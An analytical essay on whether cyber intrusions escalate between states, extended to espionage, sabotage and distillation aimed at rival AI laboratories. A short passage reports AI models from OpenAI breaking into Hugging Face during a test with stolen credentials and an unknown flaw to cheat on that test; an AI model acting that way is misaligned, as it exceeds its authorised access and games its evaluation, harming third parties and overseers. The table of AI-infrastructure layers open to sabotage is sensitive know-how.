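A government can discover an intruder, fear an attack and still do nothing that makes war more likely. Buchanan's argument therefore also depends on the claim that fear leads to escalation, which critics have strongly disputed. Escalation may mean that a state answers hacking with armed force, or that two states break into each other's networks more often or do more damage there, without using armed force.

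*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* describes four ways a government might react to finding an intruder during a crisis. It might use force because the intrusion frightens it. It might use force mainly for other reasons, with the intrusion as an additional reason. It might dismiss the possible attack as bluster. Or it might take the danger seriously but hold back because war would do too much harm.

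The United States responded with public warnings and accusations rather than armed force after its agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage, though there was no crisis at the time.

### Lindsay's case for restraint

In the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, Lindsay accepts that states have good reasons to intrude, both to prepare attacks and to defend themselves, but he doubts that the resulting fear leads to war. States that had suffered disruptive attacks or large spying campaigns had done nothing, imposed economic sanctions, or retaliated covertly and with restraint. Buchanan's book opens with an American U-2 spy plane flying over Soviet territory by mistake during the Cuban missile crisis. Lindsay replies that the flight might have started a world war but did not, and that Buchanan has no theory of when such incidents escalate.

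Lindsay argues that this restraint exists partly because states often choose hacking to compete without fighting, and their victims usually want to avoid a fight too. He compares this with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other aggressively. Each learned what the other cared about and where it would resist. When the Soviets detected American efforts to track their nuclear forces, they came to understand their own disadvantages better. Lindsay suggests that states may have to accept constant low-level conflict to have stability at more dangerous levels.

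An intruder also has reason to avoid attacking, since a failed attack can expose the methods it uses for spying. Lindsay concludes that the difficulty of telling spies from saboteurs may be less dangerous than Buchanan thinks, because hacking is so useful for spying that intruders will usually prefer to keep watching. This is a good reason to expect few attacks, but it reassures the target only if the target knows how much the intruder values what it is learning.

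Lindsay also argues that high stakes can favour concession. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost the target 20. If the target thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 30 to it, and it will reject any settlement worth less. If it then discovers intrusions that lower its estimate to 30 per cent, war is worth only 10, and it should accept terms it would previously have refused.

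An intruder loses much of its advantage when the target discovers the intrusion. A target that can clear its networks within a week has reason to stall instead of conceding. If it expects an attack before then, it may strike first. Discovering an intrusion makes the target more likely to concede mainly when it reveals something lasting, such as the intruder's superior skill or determination to fight.

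In his reply, Buchanan agreed that no state had launched a military strike in response to a cyber attack. He still called the evidence mixed, because American officials had described Moonlight Maze in terms of war and had feared that Solar Sunrise was the prelude to an Iraqi attack. He worried most that officials would make a similar misreading during an existing crisis, when leaders might be less restrained. He added that perceptions change with leaders, and expected historians to judge Obama's administration more reserved than Donald Trump's.

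A crisis in June 2019 supported Lindsay's argument. After Iran had attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people. He instead allowed an operation to disrupt Iranian computers, and Iran did not respond violently, according to *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020). The episode suggests that leaders can treat hacking as a milder substitute for force. But neither government had to decide how to respond to an unexplained intruder in a vital network, which is the situation that worries Buchanan.

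### Beckerman and the attack on Saudi Aramco

Beckerman (2022) argues in *Is there a cyber security dilemma?* that there is not. Her premise is that states arm in response to capabilities they can observe. A government cannot count a rival's hacking tools the way it can count tanks and ships. One attack also reveals little about the next, because a tool works only against particular systems and may become useless once their owner fixes the flaw. In her view, states therefore cannot build up against each other's cyber capabilities in the way that drives an arms race.

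Her second argument is that leaders have little hard evidence about a rival's cyber capabilities, so they rely on what they already believe about who their enemies are. An intrusion therefore seldom turns a friendly state into a feared one. She also cites research suggesting that the public in the United States, Russia and Israel does not equate cyber attacks with military strikes. Leaders also have reason to prefer improving their defences, because using force to make a rival change its behaviour is demanding and carries a high risk of visible failure.

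The argument about arms races is the weaker of the two, because governments have built up their cyber forces even though they cannot count their rivals' capabilities. A state that cannot measure a rival's capabilities may prepare for the worst, and Kello treats the same lack of information as a reason to intrude. Healey and Jervis report that the United States' central cyber force grew from about 25 people in 1998 to more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, while many other countries created cyber commands. Some of this growth must reflect the spread of computers.

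Beckerman illustrates her case with Shamoon, the virus that wiped computers at Saudi Aramco in August 2012. The attackers struck during a religious holiday, when few IT staff were at work. Employees went without email for months and communicated by fax. The company sent its own planes to Southeast Asia to collect hard drives from the factories. Rebuilding its security may have cost nearly half a billion dollars. The virus did not reach the isolated systems that control oil production.

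Most observers blamed Iran, Saudi Arabia's main rival. The Saudi government left the matter to its interior ministry and never officially named a culprit. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, was invited to a conference in Saudi Arabia that month. Saudi Arabia then spent heavily on cyber defence. New versions of the virus struck Saudi organisations in later years, but Beckerman knew of no Saudi cyber attack on Iran in return.

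Shamoon shows that a government can suffer an expensive attack by a hostile neighbour without going to war. It tests Buchanan's argument less directly, because the Saudis were reacting to damage already done and could see that oil was still flowing, whereas a government that finds an unexplained implant has to guess how bad an attack might be. Beckerman presents the case as an illustration because she knew of no comparable conflict between states in which hacking had led to armed force.

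She also sets aside escalation within cyberspace, such as a move from espionage to sabotage, and tests only whether hacking leads to conventional war. Her conclusion is therefore narrower than her title suggests. Two states that never go to war can still become less secure if each responds to the other's intrusions with more of its own.

Beckerman makes one exception to her reassuring conclusion. Leaders put their own political survival first, so an operation that seems to threaten it may provoke them even if it destroys nothing. Her examples include confiscating the wealth of a ruler's supporters and turning the public against him online. By the same reasoning, a spy who breaks into the email accounts of a president's family to learn about policy could cause more alarm than one who breaks into a power company's network, if the president expects the emails to be published.

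### What the record of 272 operations can show

In a paper for the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen analysed 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89 of these, about 33 per cent, drew a retaliatory cyber operation within a year. In 54 of the 89 cases, the retaliation was minor, such as defacing a website or briefly overloading it with traffic. States that retaliated usually matched the severity of the original operation or stayed below it. None of the responses reached the levels of the paper's severity scale that imply sustained national damage or deaths.

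Only about 15 per cent of the operations were meant to degrade or destroy something. The rest were espionage or limited disruption, and espionage led to little retaliatory escalation. This is good evidence that governments can tolerate a lot of hacking, and it supports Lindsay's view that hacking can replace worse forms of conflict. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, for example, a wave of traffic hit Turkish banks and government websites, and Valeriano and Jensen observe that this was better than Russian missiles striking Turkish bases.

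The record is much weaker evidence about rare events. Suppose every operation had the same independent probability *p* of provoking an armed response. The probability of seeing no such response in 272 operations would be (1 − *p*)²⁷², which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.1 per cent. The absence of armed responses is therefore compatible, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, with a risk of about one in 90 for each operation. The dataset averages 16 operations a year, so that risk would mean an armed response about once every six years.

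Some operations are riskier than others, so the record is even less informative about the risk in a crisis. If five intrusions had come to light during serious crises between great powers and none had led to force, the same calculation would rule out only a risk above 45 per cent that such an intrusion leads to force. The United States and China provide no cases, because *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* found that they had not had a military crisis since they developed offensive cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s. It concluded that the risk of inadvertent escalation "cannot be dismissed".

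Valeriano and Jensen acknowledge that the dataset also leaves out undisclosed operations, which means it can miss retaliation as well as provocation. Healey and Jervis think that probably only a few dozen American officials know everything the United States has done to a particular adversary and what the adversary has done in return. An Iranian operation that looks unprovoked in public data could be a response to a secret American one.

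Valeriano and Jensen found evidence of past restraint, but it came from years when the United States generally operated under tighter rules. They feared that the more aggressive American policy of 2018 would lead China and Russia to treat every intrusion, including espionage, as preparation for attack, and they cited Buchanan in support.

### Escalation that stays inside networks

Valeriano and Jensen's figures also show some sign of the behaviour Buchanan describes. Of the 35 operations that drew more than minor retaliation, 25 involved American responses to repeated Russian and Chinese hacking. The Cato Institute paper explains that the Americans preferred to wait inside their adversaries' networks, gather intelligence and then strike at specific threats. Much of the stronger retaliation in the data therefore came from a state that had entered its rivals' networks for defence and then used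 its access to disrupt them. A rival that found such an intruder would have been right to fear disruption as well as spying.

Healey and Jervis argue that cyber conflict has intensified over decades, even though few incidents are direct retaliation for earlier ones. Foreign hackers broke into both American presidential campaigns in 2008 but only collected information. In 2016, Russia released the emails it had stolen. According to American intelligence agencies, President Vladimir Putin interfered in the election partly because he believed that the Panama Papers, a leak of embarrassing financial records, had been an American covert action. American hackers later disrupted the main Russian "troll farm", which spread propaganda online. If the agencies were right, Putin's suspicion about the leak contributed to a worse operation against the United States, which then retaliated, all without armed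 force.

Healey and Jervis argue that the growth of hacking reflects more than the growth of computing, because the participants themselves justify tougher measures by pointing to what their rivals have done. Iran, for instance, aimed its hackers mostly at dissidents until Stuxnet, then raced to build up its capabilities. That was escalation, but Iran was responding to sabotage that it had correctly recognised as hostile. The case supports the idea that hacking provokes more hacking better than it supports Buchanan's more specific claim about misread defensive intrusions.

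Scholars disagree about why this competition has stayed below armed conflict. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2020), in *Cyber Persistence Theory, Intelligence Contests and Strategic Competition*, call it "agreed competition". States can gain a lot through hacking that stops short of an armed attack, whereas crossing that line would let the victim respond with conventional weapons in self-defence. Lindsay and the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Joshua Rovner put more weight on the limits of deception. An operation against a valuable target is harder to hide, and one that does serious harm is likely to prompt a major investigation.

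Both explanations predict restraint, and Fischerkeller and Harknett say the known record supports them, though they limit that record to states not already in a militarised crisis or a war. They wrote their study for US Cyber Command, in support of its strategy of continuous operations against rivals, so their finding that such competition does not tend to escalate suited their sponsor.

### Whether belief in the offence is enough

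A target's fear should depend partly on how easily an intruder could do damage. In the roundtable, Slayton criticised Buchanan for accepting the common view that cyberspace favours the offence. She found this surprising because his book describes at length how difficult offensive operations are. It also recommends better basic defences, which would be nearly futile if attackers always had the advantage.

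Slayton argues that the offence-defence balance depends on which two adversaries are involved. Old computers and industrial control systems are hard to patch, but a network in a hostile country may be hard to enter if its owner keeps it off the internet. A well-managed organisation can also defend itself more cheaply than a badly managed one. China might therefore find some American utilities easy to attack and a military network very hard, while a third country might struggle with both.

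Buchanan replied that he had never meant to claim that offence has a general advantage, and agreed that it makes more sense to assess the balance for each pair of adversaries. He argued that the true balance matters less to the cybersecurity dilemma than what policymakers believe it to be. He cited statements by Obama and senior military and intelligence leaders, along with Chinese doctrine, as evidence that many believe offence has the advantage.

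Europe before 1914 supports Buchanan on this point, since leaders' mistaken faith in attack shaped their plans. But Slayton questions his evidence, because officials who say that offence dominates are often asking for more money and authority to conduct offensive operations. Their speeches are therefore an imperfect guide to what they think, though she allows that the officials may be sincere and still wrong. American policy is somewhat better evidence. Cyber Command's 2018 strategy called for countering attacks close to their origin, although it also enlarged the command's role.

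Even if hackers have a real advantage, that need not make war more likely. Slayton cites Gartzke's argument that if an attacking army depends more on its command networks than a defending army does, easy hacking will help the defender. An invasion fleet has to coordinate hundreds of ships, so a network failure could harm it more than it would harm troops in prepared positions. Hacking would then make conquest harder. But the attacker chooses the date and can disrupt the defender's networks just before it moves.

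### Doubt about who is behind an intrusion

Kollars argues that Buchanan's version of the security dilemma leaves out the victim's doubt about how closely hackers are tied to a government. WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals and demanded payment, reportedly came from a group affiliated with North Korea, but it looked like a crime for money, and it was hard to tell how far the state had directed it. Kollars suggests that a victim may decide against escalating because the government it suspects may only have benefited from someone else's intrusion.

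Buchanan is more sceptical about how much independent hackers matter, because some operations need resources that only a state has. In 2015, for example, China used its internet censorship system to attack the software-sharing site GitHub. Independent hackers are also unlikely to carry out an intrusion that takes years and requires detailed knowledge of a power grid. The intrusions that would frighten a government most therefore usually have few suspects.

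Doubt about who is behind an intrusion can also increase the risk of escalation. Beckerman observes that victims tend to fill gaps in the evidence by suspecting an existing enemy. She finds this reassuring because it means hacking rarely creates new conflicts. But it also means a third party's intrusion could worsen an old one, and American officials did suspect Iraq in Solar Sunrise. Attackers have less reason to hold back if they expect to escape blame, and Fischerkeller and Harknett's account of restraint assumes that the victim of a serious attack would probably identify the attacker.

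### How a crisis could change the incentives

Healey and Jervis accept that there are good reasons why hacking has not led to war between states. They think these reasons apply only in certain circumstances, which they sort into four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Circumstances | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure release | Relative peace, or both sides strongly want to limit the conflict | States hack instead of using force |
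| Spark | Growing tension over hacking itself | A cyber operation causes a wider crisis |
| Pull out the big guns | Frequent crises over other matters | States hack more aggressively and tolerate less |
| Escalation inversion | An acute crisis in which war seems likely | Early cyber attacks hasten war |

Intrusions may have led to little escalation so far in large part because states learned to hack after 1991, when major powers were mostly at peace and avoided attacks of any kind on each other. If crises between them become more frequent, a government may see an operation it would have ignored in calmer times as the start of a war.

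The escalation inversion depends on the belief that cyber attacks work best as a surprise. A leader who expects peace gains little from disabling a rival's communications, but one who expects war within days may want to do it before the rival strengthens its defences or strikes first, especially if waiting could mean losing access. Healey and Jervis compare this with the mobilisation timetables of 1914, which made each government afraid of acting too late.

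They also warn that reluctance to answer cyber attacks with force could itself lead to escalation. A survey by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were much less willing to retaliate with force for a cyber attack than for a military strike that did the same damage. Many scholars think this reluctance limits escalation, but a rival that knows about it may disable American systems in the belief that the risk is low, only to find that the president is willing to retaliate with force.

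According to Lindsay, war games that Schneider ran with American officials are evidence against the idea that fear of intrusion leads to escalation, because players avoided cyber operations early in a crisis as too provocative and later preferred military force as more effective.

Leaders may also have less control in a crisis than they think. During the Cuban missile crisis, American naval commanders used depth charges against Soviet submarines that carried nuclear weapons, because that was standard procedure. Healey and Jervis expect hackers to be breaking into rival networks before the next such crisis, some of them in groups that their governments only loosely control. An operation that a commander approved months earlier could be discovered at the height of the crisis.

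Jervis revised his old description of a "doubly dangerous" world, and he and Healey called cyber conflict perhaps "quintuply dangerous". The first two dangers are a perceived advantage for the offence and the difficulty of telling attack from defence or spying. They added the large number of participants, the constant secret use of cyber capabilities, and the complexity that makes mistakes likely. This is a prediction about conditions that have rarely occurred together, and they call their conclusion preliminary. Lindsay's evidence comes almost entirely from calmer conditions.

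### Nuclear command systems

A misunderstanding is probably most dangerous when it involves the networks a state uses to control its nuclear weapons, which detect missile launches, inform leaders and carry their orders. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, points out that two nuclear-armed rivals each have a strong reason to monitor the other's nuclear forces, particularly in a crisis. A state might enter its rival's networks only to check that no attack was coming. The rival would have to consider that the same intruder could reveal the location of its mobile missiles or interfere with an order to launch them.

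Acton doubts that an attacker could permanently shut down a rival's nuclear command system. He thinks an attack could at best act as a "pause button" that delays retaliation, and that even this would be hard because states probably have several separate systems. But escalation depends on whether the rival believes an attack might work. Chinese analysts have shown that they are acutely aware of this vulnerability, while Russian experts publicly disagree about whether their country's systems are exposed.

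Acton describes several ways a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack. It could mistake espionage for sabotage, because analysing malicious code may take longer than leaders have to decide. Code meant for a conventional military network could also spread accidentally into a nuclear one, or the state could blame its rival for someone else's intrusion.

A government may fear sabotage even if it finds no intruder and its systems seem healthy, because a good cyber attack could stay hidden until a launch order failed. Operators might also blame hackers for a fault caused by old equipment, especially if they would otherwise be held responsible for it. A false belief that someone has sabotaged a network may last much longer than a false warning of incoming missiles, which is disproved when no missiles arrive.

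Conventional operations can create the same fear when one system serves both conventional and nuclear forces. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) warns that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten such shared systems, including those in space. An intruder tracking a rival's conventional forces may therefore end up inside a system that the rival's nuclear forces also need.

A state that fears losing its nuclear weapons might disperse its missiles, threaten to use them, or in the extreme case fire some before it loses the chance. The danger exists even without a fear of being completely disarmed. The United States has no such fear today, according to Acton, but it could mistake an intrusion into its early-warning system for a Russian attempt to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear strike. American policy explicitly leaves open a nuclear response to non-nuclear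 attacks on early-warning systems.

The prospect of nuclear war is leaders' strongest reason for restraint, so even a badly frightened government may well hold back. But fear of hacking can raise the risk of nuclear war long before a crisis. Acton notes that a state worried about its command system might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of its weapons, for fear that hackers could use them to disable the weapons. It might also authorise lower-ranking officers to launch if they lose contact with their leaders. An officer could then mistake a broken communications link for the start of a war.

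## What access to a rival's AI infrastructure permits

President Trump has repeatedly said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. A government that believes this has good reason to look inside a rival's AI infrastructure, meaning the data centres, chips, networks, software, training data and stored models that companies use to build and run advanced AI. The same access may also let it slow or ruin the rival's work.

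### Why a state would look inside

One motive for intrusion is to copy a model. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, if they have enough suitable chips. This is more like stealing engine designs than like defence, though a government that fears falling behind may see it as self-protection.

A government may also want to know how close its rival is to a dangerous or decisive capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals where a state's missile submarines are. Public releases are a poor guide to such progress because developers test models internally first. In July 2026, AI models from OpenAI broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI disclosed that one of them was "even more capable"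 than the model it had just released (Associated Press, *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*, 2026).

The motive closest to the one Buchanan describes is to watch for attacks that a rival plans with AI. *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* (Stan, 2026) says, citing anonymous sources, that American officials intended to put such attacks at the top of their list for Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026. The concern has some basis. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes a campaign in August and September 2026 in which one person or a small team used AI to run 25 operations against at least 19 organisations.

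Breaking into an AI developer might not have revealed that campaign. The attackers used models from the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek but directed the campaign from a server in Hong Kong. If they ran their own copies of the models, the developers would have had no record of what they asked. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that Google suspects another group, UNC6508, of running AI inside cloud systems it had already breached, which makes outside monitoring harder. A defender might learn more about such attacks from the hackers' own computers, as the NSA did in BYZANTINE CANDOR. Access to the developer is most useful when the attackers depend on a model that the developer hasn't released for others to run.

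### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states can deter each other from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage any AI project that endangers them. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Spies would first gather information about the project and identify targets. The state could then covertly degrade the training, openly attack the data centre through its networks or, as a last resort, bomb it. A government can therefore use the same intelligence to judge whether a project is a threat and to choose where to strike.

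*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects may arise by default, and that the threat alone might be enough to deter provocative AI development.

The threat deters only if each side believes the other is ready to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues want that readiness to be common knowledge, along with an agreed ladder of escalation, so that nobody misreads an act of sabotage. But the same belief makes an ordinary spy look more dangerous. The target in the earlier example acts when it puts the chance of a planned attack above 10 per cent. If a rival's declared policy of sabotage raises the target's starting estimate from 5 to 15 per cent, the target will act even on evidence that fits a spy and a saboteur equally well. A ladder can settle how serious each act is, but the target still has to guess what an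 intruder will do next.

### What each layer reveals and what it exposes

The harm an intruder could do depends on which part of the programme he has entered and what permissions he has there. The table is an inference from how organisations commonly assign permissions, and companies' practices will vary.

| Layer | What a spy learns | What the same permissions could allow | Can reading be separated from changing? |
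|---|---|---|---|
| Staff networks | Plans, test results, who works on what | Deleting or forging messages; moving on to other systems | Partly. Access to read one mailbox can be narrow, but control of an employee's computer usually allows both |
| Code | Training methods and settings | Introducing faults that affect later training | Yes, if the account can only read. Engineers' accounts usually allow both |
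| Training data | What the developer wants the model to learn | Removing or corrupting data, so that the model learns badly | Yes for stored copies; much less so for the systems that prepare the data |
| Training clusters | The size, speed and progress of a training run | Stopping or degrading the run; losing saved work | Yes for someone who sees only progress reports; hardly at all for an administrator |
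| Stored weights | The model itself, which the spy's government can run and test | Deleting or altering the developer's copies | Yes. Copying needs only permission to read, though an intruder may hold more |
| Power and cooling | How much power the site uses, and when | Shutting the site down or damaging equipment | Yes for meter readings; no for the controls |

For most layers, a company can grant permission to read without granting permission to make changes. This limits what an intruder can do and gives investigators some evidence of the intruder's purpose, since read-only permission cannot be used to cause damage. But intruders take whatever permissions come with the accounts they capture, and even a spy has good reason to want an administrator's account, because it gives access to more of the network.

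The Hong Kong campaign shows that an operation to collect information can also alter the victim's systems. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, judged with moderate confidence that the campaign was meant to gather intelligence for China. The attackers also overwrote a live ballot document at an industry standards body and created new administrator accounts at a semiconductor company. Neither act sabotaged an AI project, but a victim that discovered either one could reasonably have doubted that the intruder only wanted to collect information.

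Damage could stay hidden longest in the layers that hold the most secrets. Engineers notice at once when the cooling stops, but if sabotage makes a model learn badly, they may blame poor design. A laboratory that finds an intruder in its code or data can therefore take little comfort from seeing no damage.

The purpose of an intrusion is easier to judge when the target is a data centre's power or cooling system. A spy could learn little there except the site's consumption, and satellite images can already show where a large data centre is. An intruder in the cooling controls therefore looks like a saboteur, as an intruder in a substation's controls does.

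### Copying a model and monitoring a programme

A spy can copy a model's weights once and leave, but monitoring a rival's progress requires continued access, which a saboteur also needs. This distinction is an inference from what each task involves, and public cases provide little evidence for or against it.

Suppose a laboratory has a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering any given intruder in its networks. An intruder who needs a month to find and copy the model weights runs a 5 per cent risk of discovery, while one who monitors the laboratory for two years runs a risk of 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent. If rivals attempt theft and monitoring equally often, about 93 per cent of the intruders the laboratory discovers will be there to monitor it. Most of the intruders whose intentions it has to judge will therefore have the kind of lasting access that an attack requires.

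Unfortunately for a state with defensive aims, monitoring a rival's AI programme for signs of danger looks more like preparation for sabotage than stealing a model does, even though it takes less from the rival. Stealing a model takes something valuable but does not necessarily leave the thief able to do more harm.

The example ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* reverses this order, with reading staff communications on the lowest rung and stealing weights one rung higher, beside covert attacks on training. That ranking makes sense as a measure of how each act affects the balance of power, but it is a misleading guide to what an intruder could do next. Someone who reads engineers' messages for two years stays on the lowest rung even if he could have damaged their work at any time.

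The difference between copying and monitoring shrinks when models go out of date quickly. In September 2026, ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models, according to a Nikkei count cited by NDTV. A state that wants to keep up by copying has to come back for each new model or stay in the network. But a state that mainly wants to know what a particular model can do may need only one copy, since it can test the model on its own computers.

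A spy monitoring an AI laboratory may also turn to sabotage because of what he reads there, even without the kind of quarrel that might prompt a spy in a foreign ministry to do so. This could happen if his government has decided to stop any project that comes too close to a decisive capability. The closer the laboratory is to success, the more it has to fear from an intruder who has so far only read its files. But the intruder may also report that the project is nowhere near that point, and so prevent an attack that his government might have launched out of ignorance.

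### Intruders in utilities and in laboratories

American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage partly because it had entered water and power companies, where a spy has little to learn. We infer that this reasoning does not apply to an AI laboratory, which has many secrets to steal.

In the earlier example, finding an intruder on a substation's controls raised the estimate of sabotage from 5 per cent to 34 per cent. An AI laboratory attracts both spies and saboteurs. If a rival planning sabotage is no more likely to break in than one that only wants to spy, finding an intruder there leaves the estimate at 5 per cent, and the target holds back.

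A saboteur inside an AI laboratory's systems can pass for a spy, and a spy has no easy way to look harmless. The intruder's location may help engineers somewhat in judging his purpose, since they would worry more about someone who can change a training run than about someone in the recruitment department's email. But the most valuable secrets are in systems that are also worth damaging, and engineers will learn little about an intruder's purpose from finding him there.

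China accused the NSA of hacking its national time centre, alleging both data theft and potential sabotage, according to CyberScoop's *China's spy agency accuses NSA of yearslong attack*. An AI laboratory could make both accusations after almost any serious intrusion, and outsiders would find it hard to rule out either.

### Known spying on AI companies

Most public reports of spying on AI developers give little detail or describe failed attempts. In 2024, OpenAI said that a suspected Chinese group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to its staff. Fortune (2024) reports that the malware could have taken screenshots and copied data, but OpenAI's security controls stopped the emails. In May of that year, Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) had described an unusually narrow campaign against AI experts at an unnamed American company.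 Those attackers also posed as a user with a problem, so the two reports may concern the same campaign. The malware's ability to take screenshots and copy files suggests spying, though such malware could also have been a first step towards something else.

The security firm CrowdStrike attributed more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to hackers linked to China, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). The firm concluded that these hackers were the biggest espionage threat to the industry, according to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026). This is weaker evidence about AI developers in particular, because CrowdStrike called AI capabilities only "likely" targets and, according to Security Boulevard's *Chinese Cyber Campaigns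 Intensify as AI Becomes Strategic Target* (2026), did not identify specific victims.

Other intrusions have affected fields close to AI development but have not clearly reached AI development itself. Seven of the targets in the Hong Kong campaign were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing. QTFY entered three American national laboratories in 2024, and UNC6508 has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations. The public accounts do not establish that either group was targeting AI.

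A spy may also be an employee. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm. In October 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was 90 per cent sure that Chinese spies were inside both companies. He published no evidence, and Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. The same report says researchers from China make up 38 per cent of the top AI specialists working in the United States, but this share is not evidence that any of them is a spy.

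If Coxon is right, the problem of permissions becomes harder, because an engineer whose job includes changing the code already has the access a saboteur would want.

The Hugging Face intrusion is a warning against blaming states too quickly. OpenAI's models broke in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, looking for information that would help them cheat on a test. Hugging Face correctly suspected an AI agent from a leading laboratory because the intruder was so sophisticated. If the same thing had happened to a company working on military AI during a crisis over Taiwan, officials might well have suspected China first.

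Nearly all these accounts come from American companies and agencies, which are unlikely to disclose American spying on Chinese AI developers. The NSA is unlikely to have ignored those developers, given its earlier operation against Huawei.

### Distillation and China's reply

American officials have given much more detail about distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on another's answers. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains that the developer does not need the other model's code or weights. In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused actors based mostly in China of copying American models this way on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

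On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. According to the advisory, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024 and extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. They used ordinary customer interfaces, shared subscriptions and resellers that concealed where the requests came from. The agencies thought this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that Beijing ordered it.

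Some of the advisory's dates are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The discrepancy does not undermine the general charge, and Anthropic offers some support for it. The company, which has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, says it has disrupted distillation by seven laboratories in China since it first reported the practice in February 2026.

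China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day, calling the accusation baseless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. Much of the Commerce Ministry's argument concerns whether distillation is legitimate, and the ministry complains that American user agreements contain unfair geographical restrictions. This argument is a weaker answer to the charge that Chinese companies disguised their requests to get around those restrictions.

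Querying a model through a customer account is not an intrusion into the developer's internal network, even if it breaks the terms of use. It gives the customer no control over the weights or the training cluster. A state that gets what it wants through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers, has less reason to steal the weights of a released model, although it learns little about unreleased models.

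American officials treated distillation as a national security matter. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that CISA's acting director said it threatened to close the gap between Chinese and American companies. China's Commerce Ministry objected that Washington was "smearing common industry practices as attacks". Officials can evidently feel threatened by copying that could never turn into sabotage, because they fear losing their lead.

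### Whether states have sabotaged AI training

None of these accounts describes a state sabotaging the training of an AI model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites a long history of states sabotaging rivals' military technology, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet as their precedent. Both say that states might sabotage AI projects.

The measure described here that most resembles sabotage is defensive. The September advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training material. Providers could vary a model's style or reasoning while keeping the information correct, or quietly send suspected distillers to a weaker model. Although providers would be changing their own product and would not need to enter a Chinese network, a Chinese developer whose new model turned out badly might still call it sabotage.

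It is uncertain whether any state has covertly sabotaged AI training, and a lack of public cases would be only weak evidence that none has. If each operation had a 10 per cent chance of ever becoming public, there would be a 59 per cent chance that five operations all stayed secret. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable even without faults, which makes sabotage easier to hide.

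The unpredictability of training can also create false alarms. Suppose a laboratory finds a spy and puts the chance that he has sabotaged its current training run at 5 per cent. Suppose also that one run in ten disappoints without sabotage, and nine in ten disappoint with it. If the run then disappoints, the estimated chance of sabotage rises to about 32 per cent. A state that only wanted to spy could therefore be blamed for its rival's engineering mistakes.

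### How alarming a delay would be

Sabotage that delays a developer by three months would kill nobody, and the developer could start again from a saved copy of the model if the saboteur had not corrupted it. Hendrycks and colleagues think some covert attacks on AI projects would cause "minimal diplomatic fallout". Stuxnet partly supports this view, since it also worked mainly by causing delay, and Iran responded by building up its hacking forces but did not go to war. A government that itself fears losing control of advanced AI might even see some benefit in slowing down.

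The same delay could look much worse to a government that expects the winner of the race to gain lasting dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage because they believe superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, but that is also a reason to doubt that the victim would take sabotage calmly. They recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, which shows that leaders can fear a decisive weapon and still hold back.

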